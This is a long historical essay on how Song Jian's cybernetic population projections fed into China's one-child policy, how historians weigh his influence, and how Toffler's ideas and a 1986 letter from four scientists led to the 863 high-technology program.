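A target like this, calculated by dividing supply by need per person, is less certain than it looks. If people need a third less than the planners assumed, the optimum rises by half, and if the supply doubles, the optimum doubles. China harvested about 320 million tonnes of grain in 1980 and about 700 million in 2024. It now has twice Song's optimal population, and people eat far better than they did in 1980. Some of this improvement depends on imports, including about 100 million tonnes of soybeans a year, largely to feed animals. But the ability to import food is another reason not to base a country's ideal population on its own harvests.

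The population target almost determined the policy. With two children per woman, China would still have about 1.5 billion people in 2080, so a two-child rule could not meet a goal of 700 million within a century. Song's group called it optimal to cut fertility to one child per woman by 1985, hold it there for 20 to 40 years, and then let it rise slowly to the replacement level.

In *The Problem of Population Control*, a survey for an encyclopedia of control engineering, Song named optimal control as one of the main parts of his theory. This method is risky for social policy because, when the aim is to reach a target as fast as possible, the best solution is usually to push the control to its limit, hold it there, and then switch. A rocket engineer expects this, because the quickest way to turn a rocket is to use full thrust and then full reverse thrust. With births, the limit is the lowest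 fertility the modeller is willing to consider. Had Song's group allowed an average of half a child per woman, the fastest route would probably have used that figure instead of one. The figure of one child per woman came from a judgement about what people would bear, not from the mathematics.

### What the projections assumed

The most doubtful assumption was that fertility would stay constant for a century. It had fallen from almost six children per woman in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) finds that as much as three-quarters of the decline since 1970 came before the one-child policy began. Holding a rate constant is a legitimate and common way for demographers to show what it would lead to. But all five projections in the table held fertility constant, and none showed it continuing to fall under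 the policies China already had.

Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng tried to fill that gap in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China* (2019). They used statistical comparisons to build a "synthetic China" without the birth policies of the 1970s. They concluded that if the country had kept the milder rules of 1973 and developed in the usual way, its fertility and total population would have followed very similar paths to the real ones. Nobody in 1979 could have known how fast China would grow richer, but demographers elsewhere had made the same kind of mistake. Bacaër mentions that French projections made in 1968 for 1985 missed the fall in births during the 1970s.

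Song's data were also weak. China had held no census since 1964. The World Bank's *Demographic Trends in China from 1950 to 1982* says that very little hard information was available for many years, and the foreword to a 1982 paper by the demographer Keyfitz calls outside knowledge of the subject "remarkably inadequate". The team had surveys that foreigners lacked, but their fertility figure for 1978, 2.3, was well below the 2.7 or so that a large survey found in 1982. Interpolating between the team's projections gives about 3.4 billion people in 2080 at a constant rate of 2.75, compared with 2.12 billion at 2.3. This difference of less than half a child per woman adds more than a billion people, so better data would have made the outlook more alarming.

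The share of girls, *f*, was a constant in the equation, but in practice it depended on *b*. Many couples wanted a son, and the fewer children the state allowed them, the more likely they were to abort a daughter. The share of girls among newborns dropped to 0.45 by 2005, or about 122 boys for every 100 girls. With so few girls, replacement takes about 2.37 children per woman instead of 2.19, so the policy shrank the next generation in a way the model left out.

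The team could have read the number of old people directly from the model's output, because the equation tracks every age. But they compared fertility rates by the total population each would produce, and their target was also a total. At one child per woman, each generation is less than half the size of the one before. People over 65 made up 5 per cent of China's population in 1981 and 13 per cent in 2020. In 2012 the demographer Zeng Yi projected that their share would reach 28.6 per cent in 2050 and 37.2 per cent in 2080 if the birth rules of the time, which had many exceptions, stayed the same.

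The least realistic part of the model may have been its assumption that the state could control fertility as directly as motors move a missile's fins. The fertility rate depended on the decisions of more than a hundred million couples, some of whom hid pregnancies. Later it also depended on a generation of only children, who wanted small families even when the state began encouraging larger ones. Song did not change his mind. In a 2010 essay quoted by Kanebridge News, he wrote that China had defused a "population explosion". He also estimated that the population would not start to shrink until after 2035, but it began shrinking in 2022.

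### Spacing births instead

In 1985 John Bongaarts and Susan Greenhalgh proposed an alternative to the one-child policy in *Population and Development Review*. It would have allowed every couple two children, provided they started late and left a long gap before the second. Bongaarts had trained as an engineer and written his doctoral thesis on a cybernetic model of population, so he approached the problem with much the same tools as Song. Greenhalgh later became the leading historian of the one-child policy, and her earlier support for an alternative is relevant background to her account of it.

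Delaying childbirth reduces annual births even if every woman ends up with the same number of children. Suppose the average age of mothers rises by four years over two decades. Births that would have happened in twenty years are then spread over twenty-four, so each year has about a sixth fewer. Later births also lengthen the generations. A century holds almost four generations of 26 years but only a little over three of 30, so a growing population multiplies fewer times. The effect on annual births ends once the average age stops rising, but China most needed this reduction in the 1980s and 1990s, when the large generations of the 1960s were becoming parents.

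Wang, Dessalles and Chou (2022) developed a more general version in *Modelling the impact of birth control policies on China's population and age*. They kept the McKendrick equation but divided women into those without children and those with at least one, and for the second group they tracked τ, the time since the last birth. A rule sets a minimum gap between births, δ, and a mother's birth rate is zero until τ exceeds δ. They put the natural gap at about two years because long breastfeeding was common. A very large δ amounts to a strict one-child rule because women reach menopause before the gap ends.

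Using the birth and death rates of 1981, they found that a gap of just over 3.2 years would have been enough to stop growth in the long run. With a four-year gap, the population would never have passed 1.45 billion, close to the real peak of about 1.41 billion. A gap of up to five years would also have kept the over-65s below a fifth of the population in the long run. Most of the effect on growth came from the first year or two of extra delay, so the harshest rules added relatively little.

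These results depend on assumptions much like Song's, namely that birth rates by age stay at their 1981 levels and that couples obey the rule. When Wang and colleagues assumed that couples would respond by having their first child sooner and their second as soon as the rule allowed, the required gap between births had to be one or two years longer to slow growth equally. They also had the 1982 census, which Song did not. A spacing rule could still be harsh, depending on what officials did about a woman who became pregnant a year too early.

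China had required a four-year gap between births since the early 1970s. Wang and colleagues describe that campaign as encouragement, but Whyte and his co-authors show that officials already kept records of women's menstrual cycles and pressed those with unauthorised pregnancies to have abortions. Yet population growth in the 1980s stayed close to what the 2022 model gives with no spacing rule and a natural gap of two years. Births under both the old rule and the new one therefore differed from what full compliance would have produced.

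A few places tried a two-child policy. From 1985, couples in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, could have one child once the mother was 24 and a second once she was 30. Zeng counted more than 8.4 million people in pilot areas with similar rules, and argued in 2012 that more than twenty years of success there had proved the idea workable. Local officials chose to run these pilots and had reason to make them succeed, so the policy might have worked less well in the rest of the country. Still, the pilots tested how real couples behaved under a milder rule, which neither Song's model nor its successors could do.

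## How Song Jian's projections entered the one-child decision

Song Jian's group published its first report on China's population on 31 January 1980. By then the government had spent about a year urging couples to stop at one child, and several provinces had begun to penalise those who had more, so the idea did not come from Song. But the policy became stricter during 1980, while his projections were circulating in Beijing, and historians disagree about how much he influenced that change.

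### Birth quotas under Mao

China's leaders thought of births as something to plan long before the engineer Song Jian offered his projections. In February 1957 Mao complained that people had plans for producing cloth, furniture and steel but none for producing human beings, and he suggested a ministry of birth control. Whyte, Wang and Cai quote the passage, which editors cut from later versions of the speech. Mao worried less about population during the Great Leap Forward, but Zhou Enlai returned to the subject in June 1970. He told health officials that population growth belonged in the state plan, and asked what sort of planning they could do if they couldn't plan that. Feng Litian, Ma Yingtong and Leng Mou (1999) quote him in *50年来中国生育政策演变之历史轨迹* ("The historical course of China's birth policy over fifty years").

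The next year the State Council set targets to cut natural population growth to about 1 per cent a year in the cities and 1.5 per cent in the countryside by 1975. The campaign to meet them used the slogan "later, longer, fewer". Women were supposed to marry no earlier than 25 in the cities and 23 in the villages, leave at least four years between births, and stop at two children in the cities or three in the villages.

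Some factories divided permitted births among their women workers, as they did production quotas. A woman without an allotment was not supposed to get pregnant, even if she had fewer children than the limit. Officials threatened to refuse household registration to an extra child, which would leave the child without ration coupons or schooling. Doctors inserted 13.95 million intrauterine devices in 1973, more than twice as many as in 1971.

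In *China's Population Policy In Historical Context* (2016), the political scientist Tyrene White argues that without these steps the state could not have limited couples to one child. That seems right, because the officials, records and penalties were all in place when Mao died, and his successors mainly had to change the number of children allowed.

### The turn to one child

The new leaders cared above all about output per person, which falls if the population grows faster than the economy. According to *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy* (Whyte 2015), they could see China falling further behind its East Asian neighbours, and they hoped that higher living standards would repair the party's authority after the Great Leap and the Cultural Revolution.

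The best chronology of what they did next is by Liang Zhongtang (2009), in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*. Liang is a self-taught demographer, according to Marketplace's profile (2010). He opposed the one-child rule from the start. The table shows the leaders' decisions alongside the progress of Song's group.

| Date | Leaders and officials | Song's group |
|---|---|---|
| February 1978 | Premier Hua Guofeng promises to bring population growth below 1% within three years | |
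| June 1978 | The State Council's new birth planning group meets under Vice Premier Chen Muhua | Song attends the Helsinki congress |
| October 1978 | The Central Committee endorses "best one, at most two" | |
| November 1978 | | Demographers let Song's colleague Li Guangyuan listen at their conference |
| January 1979 | Officials call for economic penalties for second births | |
| August 1979 | Chen Muhua calls for zero growth by 2000 | |
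| December 1979 | Chen Muhua drops "at most two" | Li Guangyuan presents the group's method in Chengdu |
| 31 January 1980 | | The group publishes its first report |
| 2 February 1980 | Chen Muhua wants at least 90% of couples to have one child | |
| February–March 1980 | | The national press publicises the projections |
| 7 September 1980 | Hua announces a one-child rule for nearly everyone | |
| 25 September 1980 | The Central Committee issues its Open Letter | |

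The leaders may have hesitated at first. Chen Muhua's group took nearly three months to write up its June meeting, and the Central Committee then took more than a month to approve the report, which Liang considers abnormally slow. He could not find the original records of the meeting, but he suspects that the phrase "best one, at most two" entered the report only afterwards.

Officials went further at the January 1979 meeting, where they discussed draft regulations and agreed that people who had a second child should face economic restrictions. Until then, the government had urged couples to have fewer children without a general system of fines. Liang dates the one-child policy from this meeting. As further evidence, he points out that the birth planning office redesigned its statistical forms that year to count one-child couples and the certificates it had issued to them.

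Other leaders soon gave their support. On 30 March Deng Xiaoping told a party conference that China had too many people for its farmland and must work much harder at birth planning. In April Li Xiannian, a vice-chairman of the party, told another party conference that the state should encourage couples to have one child, and in June Hua called for rewards for those who did. Beijing Review (1979) reported the campaign to foreign readers on 13 April in an item headed "Families With One Child Encouraged". Pressure on women was also growing. Doctors sterilised 5.29 million women in 1979, more than twice as many as in 1978, and abortions rose from 5.39 million to 7.86 million.

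Chen Muhua did more than anyone else on record to push the policy through. She lectured senior officials on it at the Central Party School in July 1979. In a People's Daily article on 11 August, she called one child per couple the main way to reach zero growth by 2000. In December she explained that the party used to say "best one, at most two" but had now dropped "at most two".

Chen Muhua may have got the idea from Chen Yun, the economic planner. She had spent her career in the central economic agencies and, in Liang's view, was open to Chen Yun's influence. In a letter of February 1980, Vice Premier Wang Zhen wrote that Chen Yun had proposed "several years ago" to spend two years spreading the message of one child per couple. This is one man's recollection, and "several years ago" could mean 1978 or well before. Whyte, Wang and Cai assume that she also had strong support from Hua and Deng,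 though they admit that the record of how the leaders decided is still unclear.

The official reason for the policy changed twice. In 1978 the purpose of limiting births was to get population growth below 1 per cent within three years. By August 1979 it was to reach zero growth by 2000, and from February 1980 it was to keep the population under 1.2 billion in 2000. Chen Muhua kept the one-child rule each time she replaced the target, which suggests that she and her colleagues had settled on the rule first. If they had derived it from a target, they would probably have changed it when the target changed.

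### How the projections reached the top

Li Guangyuan told Liang how the work began. Song came back from Europe in 1978 with a stack of papers on forecasting population and gave them to Li, who went to the State Statistical Bureau and the Ministry of Public Security for data. That November, Li asked to attend the first national conference on population theory. The organiser, Liu Zheng of People's University, did not see what engineers had to do with population. He let Li sit in, but did not give him the conference papers or delegate status.

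Thirteen months later, at the second such conference, in Chengdu, Li told the delegates that his group could put the data into its model and print a hundred-year forecast in under an hour. Liang, who was in the room, writes that Li "conquered" the audience. The director of the State Council's birth planning office, who was also Chen Muhua's deputy, listened from the platform with obvious delight.

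Computer specialists from Xi'an Jiaotong University were also working on population forecasts, but having a computer was not enough to gain attention. One of them attended the same conference and made little impression. Liang says this was because the specialist was a less lively speaker than Li, and because her university was outside Beijing and lacked the missile ministry's political standing.

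Song's group began sending reports to officials around this time, according to an article that Wenxuecity (2024) reposted. The group also found sponsors. Early in February 1980, Qian Xuesen and the economist Xu Dixin each wrote to Chen Muhua, who replied at the end of the month. Liang infers from these letters that she had not noticed Song's work before then. This is plausible, but her deputy could have told her about Chengdu in December. Wang Zhen wrote to Hu Jiwei, the editor of the People's Daily, in a letter dated 18 February, which Song later reprinted in a collection of his own writings.

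The press campaign took about five weeks. Tamás Kocsis's Hungarian translation of Greenhalgh's 2003 article lists the publications in its references. The first report appeared in a specialist journal on world economics on 31 January, and the Xinhua news agency announced the projections on 13 February. On 7 March, less than three weeks after Wang Zhen's letter, the People's Daily printed an article on the country's population target by Song, Li Guangyuan, Yu Jingyuan and the economist Tian Xueyuan. Tian published another article, on ageing, on 18 March.

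Greenhalgh's book *Just One Child* traces the projections from Chengdu to allies in Beijing and then to Zhongnanhai, the leaders' compound. Tian later recalled five meetings there between March and May 1980, at which officials and experts discussed whether a one-child rule was workable and what harm it might do. By Greenhalgh's account, Song won over many of the officials at a secret meeting in April, although Hu Yaobang, who ran the party's Secretariat, and Zhao Ziyang, soon to be premier, doubted that the rule was feasible. The party has not published minutes, so these accounts depend on the memories of people who took part.

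On 7 September Hua told the National People's Congress that for the next twenty or thirty years nearly every couple outside thinly populated minority areas should have one child. On 25 September the Central Committee issued the Open Letter, which asked all members of the party and the Communist Youth League to "take the lead" in having one child (translation quoted in The China Project's *'One of the most troubling social policies of modern times'*, 2023). The Committee warned that at the current average of 2.2 children per couple, China would have 1.3 billion people in twenty years and more than 1.5 billion in forty. It told readers worried about ageing that the problem would not set in for at least forty years, and that the country could adopt a different policy in thirty. Couples with real difficulties could have a second child but never a third, and officials were not to use force, though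 many did.

### The critics

Liu Zheng and two colleagues at People's University had reached the leadership before Song did. In March 1979 they wrote a report that went to a central party conference in April. They wanted the state to promote one child and firmly prevent third births, but they did not object to a second. Many people later thought this report was the origin of the one-child policy. Liu told Liang in the early 1990s that he and his colleagues had published it in 1980 to show that only one of its five proposals mentioned having a single child.

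Liang Zhongtang objected more fundamentally. At Chengdu he argued that the rule would hurt peasants most, because they needed children to work the farm and support them in old age. Village daughters usually joined their husbands' families when they married, so a couple whose only child was a girl could have nobody to look after them. According to Salvo's *China Bound*, a review of Greenhalgh's book, Liang also predicted that China would have 150 million "gloomy and lonely old people" within a few decades. He proposed letting couples have two children, spaced well apart.

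These critics lost partly because Mao had nearly abolished their field. Greenhalgh told UC Irvine that sociology and demography were "essentially demolished" under him, while most defence scientists could keep working. The demographers of 1979 had few colleagues, little training in mathematics and no computers. Song, by contrast, once told American population specialists that people would believe anything he said because he was a mathematician.

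The leaders' targets hurt the critics at least as much. Once Chen Muhua had announced zero growth by 2000, anyone who recommended two children was in effect telling a vice premier that her target was impossible. Song calculated that a population averaging two children per woman would keep growing until about 2050. Liu could hardly attack the target, because he accepted that the state should reduce births and disagreed mainly about how far. Liang did attack the policy itself, but he was then an unknown teacher from Shanxi, with no general to take his paper to the leaders. His argument about peasants was also harder to quantify than Song's, since nobody could calculate how many families would hide a pregnancy or kill a daughter.

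### The case for Song's influence, and against it

In *Missile Science, Population Science*, Greenhalgh argues that Song used cybernetics to "redefine the nation's population problem" for China's leaders. The demographers had treated population as one part of the economic plan, to be kept in balance with production. Song presented it as a century-long crisis that could leave the country short of food and water, and for which a computer could find the best solution. Leaders who accepted that description and Song's ideal population size had little choice but to accept a one-child limit for all couples.

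Greenhalgh also distinguishes between encouraging people to have one child and requiring nearly everyone to do so. Feng Litian and his co-authors support this distinction, although they do not mention Song. They treat everything up to the summer of 1980 as part of "later, longer, fewer", because two children were still acceptable. They date the real tightening to that September. After that, they argue, "encourage" in official documents meant that a couple could have only one child unless they qualified for an exception.

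Whyte, Wang and Cai say that the leadership was already contemplating a one-child policy in 1978, and that Song's projections then supplied "a ready and purportedly scientific rationale". Greenhalgh herself wrote in a 1990 article, *The Evolution of the One-child Policy in Shaanxi, 1979–88*, that the leaders had decided on drastic limits months before December 1978 and announced the policy in January 1979. She may well have changed her mind after interviewing more insiders, but the dates she gave in 1990 fit Liang's chronology.

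Liang goes furthest, saying that by the time Song's group surfaced in February 1980, the policy was like an arrow that had left the bow. In his view, the group only publicised and justified what leaders had proposed, as Chinese scholars generally do. In 2018 the demographer Daniel Goodkind similarly likened the group to expert witnesses for a government that had already made up its mind. Liang lost the argument in Chengdu and may be unfair to the winners, but he spent decades fighting the policy and had no obvious reason to protect Song from blame for it.

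White takes the opposite view, writing that the scientists persuaded Deng of the policy's "absolute necessity". She may be right, but she quotes nothing from Deng to show it, and he was calling for much stronger birth planning before Song's group had published anything.

Both sides accept that the leaders wanted fewer births before they heard of Song, that his data were poor, and that his connections and computers helped him defeat the demographers. Whyte, Wang and Cai cite Greenhalgh's book as a source for their own explanation. Whyte had combined the two accounts in an earlier essay for E-International Relations, in which a well-connected rocket scientist appeared at about the time the leaders were eager for tighter limits. The remaining disagreement is over whether the leaders would have made the rule nearly universal in 1980 without Song.

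### What Song changed

Song originated neither the goal of cutting births nor the one-child limit, and the idea of applying the limit to almost everybody may also have come before him. On 2 February 1980 Chen Muhua said that 95 per cent of urban couples and 90 per cent of rural ones would have to stop at one child if the population was to be kept to about 1.2 billion in 2000. If the remaining couples had two, the average would be about 1.1 children. Song's projections put the population at about 1.05 billion in 2000 if women had one child each, so an average of 1.1 would leave it well below 1.2 billion. Chen had probably used someone else's calculation, or allowed for couples being slow to comply.

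By Song's own figures, too, China could stay under the 1.2 billion limit without a strict one-child rule. His team projected that at an average of 1.5 children per woman, the population would peak at 1.17 billion around 2030. Liang says that later forecasts based on the 1982 census, including Song's, also showed that peasants could have two children without breaking the limit. Feng Litian's group disagrees, citing a mid-1980s calculation in which even 1.5 children per woman would have broken it. But in 1980, leaders could have used Song's own tables to make a scientific case for a milder rule.

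The leaders also did not adopt the part of Song's work that most clearly required a one-child limit. They preferred less frightening numbers for nearer dates. They never announced a target of 700 million people, and the forecast of four billion does not appear in the Open Letter.

Song's influence is easier to see in how long the leaders expected the rule to last. Before 1980 their targets ended in 2000. Song's group had recommended holding fertility at one child for 20 to 40 years, and Hua then spoke of 20 or 30 years, while the Open Letter gave 30. The reassurance about ageing also looks like the group's work. It was a forecast that addressed the critics' best objection, and few people in China outside the group could have made it. Tian had also written about ageing that March. But politicians could have chosen 30 years because it is about one generation, so this evidence is suggestive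 at most.

The leaders' behaviour after 1980 suggests that Song did not convince all of them. On 10 September 1981, less than a year after the Open Letter, the Secretariat discussed two options for relaxing the rule in the countryside, one of which was to let every rural couple have a second child. That December, most provincial party secretaries wanted to keep strict limits and none argued for relaxing them, so the leadership chose a narrower exception. In 1984 the Secretariat privately told the birth planning commission that allowing second children would not be very dangerous if officials could prevent larger families. People who believed that a one-child limit was the only solution would not have said this. However, Hu Yaobang had been sceptical all along, and the Secretariat's view does not show what Deng or Chen Yun thought.

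Song was mostly responsible for the scientific justification of the policy. He probably also made it somewhat stricter in 1980 than it would otherwise have been, by giving Chen Muhua and Wang Zhen an answer to colleagues who doubted that it was necessary. He may have brought the decision forward by some months. Geert Jan Olsder, the Dutch mathematician who had interested Song in the subject, thinks China would have adopted some population policy even if the two had never met, though perhaps later. No leader is recorded as saying that the projections changed his or her mind, and in the only surviving remark about where the idea came from, Wang Zhen credited Chen Yun in his letter.

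### How many births the policy prevented

A scientist can persuade leaders to adopt a policy that has no effect, so whether the one-child policy worked is a separate question. Chinese officials have long claimed that it prevented 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai traced this number to a study from the late 1990s for the national birth planning commission. Its researchers drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and calculated that there had been 338 million fewer births than the line implied. Officials later raised the figure to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the steep fall in birth rates during the 1970s.

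Gietel-Basten and colleagues tried to do better with their synthetic China, a weighted average of other countries. The weights *w*ⱼ add up to one, and the researchers chose them so that the average matched China before each policy in fertility, income, schooling and some other respects. The estimated effect in a later year is China's total fertility rate minus the average:

effect = TFR(China) − Σ *w*ⱼ TFR(*j*)

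A study comparing China with a synthetic country estimated that the "later, longer, fewer" policy had reduced China's population by about 85 million by 1979. It did not find a similar reduction from the one-child policy. China's fertility in the 1980s was higher than the synthetic country's, which implied 70 million more people by 2015, but this effect was not statistically significant.

Goodkind (2019) replied in the same journal with *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"*. His strongest objection is that South Korea makes up 75 per cent of the synthetic China for the one-child period. South Korea's economy and birth rate were changing about as fast as any in the world, so the comparison assumes that Chinese fertility would have fallen almost as fast without the policy. The method also needed complete data, which excluded 123 countries, most of them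 poorer and with higher fertility.

Goodkind argues that births would have rebounded after 1979 if the state had not tightened the rules. Women who had postponed children in the 1970s still wanted them. The government was breaking up the collective farms, which had supported the old and helped officials monitor pregnancies. It had also relaxed the rules on late marriage. He assumes that fertility would have climbed from 2.8 children per woman to 4.0, Taiwan's rate ten years after its fertility had matched China's 1970 level. He estimates that without any of the limits imposed since 1970, China would have well over half a billion more people.

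A rise to 4.0 would have been extraordinary, and Goodkind concedes that few countries have seen anything like it. But there was some upward pressure on fertility, which rose in rural areas from 2.48 in 1980 to 3.32 in 1982, even under the stricter rule. Feng Litian and his colleagues blame the rule itself. They think peasants resisted it so fiercely that officials in some places stopped enforcing any limit. Earlier marriage also explains part of the rise. The policy probably prevented many births in the 1980s, when doctors were performing up to 20 million sterilisations a year, but far fewer than 400 million.

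## Forecasts of a technological revolution in the 1980s and the letter that began the 863 Program

Zhao Ziyang, who had doubted that a one-child rule was feasible, became premier in September 1980. In 1983 he told his officials that computers and genetic engineering would transform the world's economies within decades, an idea he said came partly from a popular book by the American writer Alvin Toffler. In March 1986 four veteran Chinese scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping about the same changes. Deng replied in two days, and by the end of the year the government had promised 10 billion yuan for advanced research.

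### How Toffler reached the premier

Toffler had become famous with *Future Shock* (1970), which sold millions of copies. In *The Third Wave* (1980), written with help from his wife, Heidi, he divided history into three waves of change. The first was farming, the second was industry, and the third was an emerging civilisation with new sources of energy, new kinds of company and family, and an economy built on information. He called China "the world's biggest First Wave nation", but thought poor countries might reach the third wave without repeating the whole of the second.

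Dong Leshan, a translator at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, found on a trip to the United States in 1981 that Toffler's book was being widely discussed, and he described it at length in the magazine *Dushu*. The Chinese Society for Futures Studies, a group of scientists, economists and officials that included Qian Xuesen, then invited Toffler to lecture, and he offered to pay his own way. In January 1983 he spoke at the Academy of Social Sciences, where the party ideologist Hu Qiaomu reportedly tried to keep the audience small, and in Shanghai he met the mayor, Wang Daohan. His hosts repeatedly asked him whether China had to go through the traditional industrial revolution to feed its people.

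That March a Beijing publisher printed 3,000 copies of a translation for restricted circulation, leaving out the critical references to Marx. The book spread quickly through government offices, where officials already wanted forecasts. Deng had called in 1982 for China to quadruple its output by 2000, and in August 1983 Zhao approved a research project on what the country might look like by then.

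A report by Huan Xiang, a diplomat who advised Zhao, seems to have done the most to interest the premier. Huan sorted industries by whether they depended mainly on labour, capital or knowledge, categories that roughly matched Toffler's waves. His categories were easier to use in planning because a country can have all three kinds of industry at once, whereas Toffler's waves follow one another.

### What Zhao said and ordered

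Nearly 500 leaked documents from Zhao's career, published in 2016, show how he used these ideas. On 9 October 1983 he opened a conference of economic and science officials. He cited Toffler, Japanese reports on technology, and *Megatrends* by the American forecaster John Naisbitt. He said all these writers thought that Western countries had become highly industrialised in the 1950s and 1960s and were now becoming information societies. He expected the new technologies to change production within a few decades, and said China should take them into account in its plans for the next ten to twenty years. He also credited Toffler with the view that a developing country could take "an entirely new route", and asked the officials where China might skip a stage of industrialisation.

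Talk of skipping stages recalls the Great Leap Forward, but Zhao asked for studies rather than setting production targets, which would have given local officials a reason to fake their figures.

Zhao preferred the term "new technological revolution" to Toffler's "third wave", and he set up two groups to work out a response. Wang Daohan led one in Shanghai, and the economist Ma Hong, president of the Academy of Social Sciences, led the other for the State Council. The second group included the future premier Zhu Rongji. Ma's organisation held a conference for about 1,600 officials and experts and a seminar for several dozen vice-ministers. In the spring of 1984 the Central Committee and the State Council held twenty lectures on the subject, with Ma and Song Jian among the speakers. Chinese economists and engineers helped to spread the forecast among officials, but they were interpreting a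 foreign author, and most of them began after Premier Zhao had asked them to.

Ma's group recommended encouraging microelectronics and bioengineering, and using them to modernise older industries and create new ones. Some participants got carried away, including a group of young officials who imagined that by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, China would be able to clone people and recreate the crowd that had heard Mao speak in Tiananmen Square.

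### The objections to *The Third Wave*

Three days after Zhao's speech, apparently by coincidence, Deng backed a campaign against "spiritual pollution", the party's name for harmful foreign and liberal ideas. On 14 February 1984 party propagandists wrote in an internal bulletin that the third wave was "not a scientific concept" and had no place in policy. They complained that Toffler had offered a rival to Marx's theory of history. In Toffler's theory, technology transforms capitalist and socialist countries alike, without any need for the working class to overthrow capitalism as Marx predicted.

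A Communist premier could hardly base policy on a theory of history that left out the party. But Marx had also taught that new means of production eventually overturn the social order, so Zhao could keep most of the theory if he stopped relying on Toffler's name. The authorities banned the book for a time. Ma told provincial officials that Toffler contradicted historical materialism, and complained that a student at Peking University had called Marxism out of date. Meanwhile his group continued its work and reported to Zhao on 13 March, and the State Council approved its programme at the end of the month. In October the Central Committee included the "new technological revolution" in its decision on economic reform.

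The ban did not last, and publishers had printed as many as a million copies by 1988. In a 1986 survey, 78.6 per cent of college students said they had read the book, though some may have said so only to seem up to date. Zhu Xiaoyan and Du Lei (2025) conclude in *新技术革命思潮在中国* ("The idea of a new technological revolution in China") that the book inspired the central leadership and that the discussion prepared the way for forty years of growth in China's information technology industry. Zhao's words support the first claim. The second is harder to believe, because South Korea and Taiwan built large electronics industries in the same decades without a campaign to promote Toffler's ideas.

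The propagandists paid little attention to the more practical objection that China still lacked most of what the second wave had given other countries. Toffler was largely wrong about China here, because it became rich mainly by industrialising. Its annual steel output rose from 40 million tonnes in 1983 to more than a billion in 2020. China did skip some equipment, and hundreds of millions of people got a mobile phone without ever having had a landline.

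### Four scientists write to Deng

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to research defences against nuclear missiles that critics called "Star Wars". Gregory Kulacki and Jeffrey Lewis describe its effect on China in *A Place for One's Mat* (2009), a history of the Chinese space programme. Some Chinese scientists thought the Americans' real aim was to advance their technology and economy in general. Experts and officials argued for almost three years about whether to respond with a large programme in advanced technology or continue with modest projects with quick returns until the country could afford more. Neither side won, so the modest projects continued.

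By 1986 other countries had responded too. In the magazine Xinmin Weekly, Liu Zhaohui (2019) lists Eureka, a programme of joint research that West European governments began in 1985, and a ten-year Japanese policy for promoting science and technology. These efforts helped the camp that wanted a large programme, because they made it harder to dismiss Star Wars as an arms race that China could not afford and did not need to enter. Western Europe and Japan were also organising research on advanced technology, though they were not planning missile shields of their own.

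The four scientists who wrote to Deng were veterans of the weapons and satellite programmes. Wang Daheng, an optics specialist, drafted the proposal. He spent more than a month revising it with the nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang, the radio engineer Chen Fangyun and Yang Jiachi, an expert on automatic spacecraft control. They dated it 3 March 1986. In a one-paragraph covering letter, they mentioned Star Wars and the reactions it would cause around the world.

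The scientists who wrote to Deng argued that new technology was changing countries' industries and methods of production, and that governments on both sides of the Cold War were competing to benefit from it. They doubted that China's focus on light industry, rural reform and basic development would be enough to keep it competitive. They proposed work in seven fields (biotechnology, space, information, lasers, automation, energy and materials) that would serve civilian and military needs but put civilian ones first. The main verb in their letter's title was *genzong*, to track or follow. They were asking Deng to keep China close enough to the leading countries to understand their work, which was much cheaper than trying to overtake them.

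The ministries had been deadlocked for years, so Wang Daheng avoided them. He asked Zhang Hong, an old office mate who had married one of Deng's daughters, to take the proposal to Deng, and Zhang did. On 5 March Deng wrote on the proposal that the matter was very important, that Zhao should gather experts and responsible officials to discuss it, and that they must decide without delay.

Many later accounts leave out Zhao, whom the party removed in 1989 after he opposed martial law against the student protesters. Editors cut Zhao's name from Deng's note when they published it. In its *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, China's Ministry of Science and Technology credits only the four scientists and Deng, praising Deng's "strategic vision and resolution". Such accounts make it seem that the letter changed Deng's mind in two days.

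Zhao's papers make the letter look less like a turning point. In September 1984, he told Song Jian to expect breakthroughs in information technology, bioengineering, new materials, new energy sources and marine engineering. The scientists' proposal 18 months later included four of these fields, and the government added the fifth, marine engineering, to the programme in 1996. The proposal also opened with the "new technological revolution", a phrase Zhao had made official. The scientists may have already shared his view, but they also knew the leaders were using this language.

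### From the letter to 10 billion yuan

On 8 March Zhao gave the task to Song Jian, who now headed the State Science and Technology Commission. Song shared it with Ding Henggao, head of the defence science commission. More than 200 scientists spent over half a year on the details, according to Du Xiangwan's *"两弹一星"和工程科技的创新发展* ("'Two bombs, one satellite' and innovation in engineering", 2019).

The experts soon disagreed over whether the programme should be mainly military or mainly civilian. On 6 April Deng decided that it should serve both purposes but put civilian uses first. Xinmin Weekly credits him with this principle, while Du, who later led the programme's laser research, credits the experts. But the four scientists had recommended the same principle to Deng a month earlier. He may have taken it from them, or he may have reached it independently, since he had been holding down military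 spending for years to help the economy.

Officials summoned Wang Ganchang to the leaders' compound and asked how much money the programme would need. According to Xinmin Weekly, he was silent for a long time, then said with difficulty that 200 million yuan a year would do. Kulacki and Lewis report a figure of only 10 million, which is hard to believe for seven fields, and say that Zhang Jinfu, a state councillor, told him at once that it would not be enough. Zhao sent Deng a plan on 25 September, and Deng approved it on 6 October. The Politburo Standing Committee agreed that month and the State Council in November. The budget of 10 billion yuan stunned all four scientists. The programme took the name 863 from the year and month of their letter.

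Ten billion yuan was about half of China's defence budget for 1986, but the plan spread it over about 15 years. That is some 670 million a year, about three times Wang's request and 3 per cent of annual defence spending. Consumer prices roughly tripled between 1986 and 2000, so the later instalments bought much less. The programme did not dominate government research either. Deng Xin'an of the Academy of Sciences reports in *我国的科技计划体制急需改革* ("China's system of science programmes urgently needs reform") that in 1996 high technology received about 17 per cent of the money in the eight main national programmes, while applied development received 63.6 per cent.

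The plan had seven fields and 15 themes. The fields were those in the letter, except that "advanced defence technology" replaced lasers. Biotechnology received nearly a third of the money and information technology about a quarter. Xinmin Weekly reported that biologists were surprised to come first, because China's modern biotechnology industry had still produced nothing in 1980.

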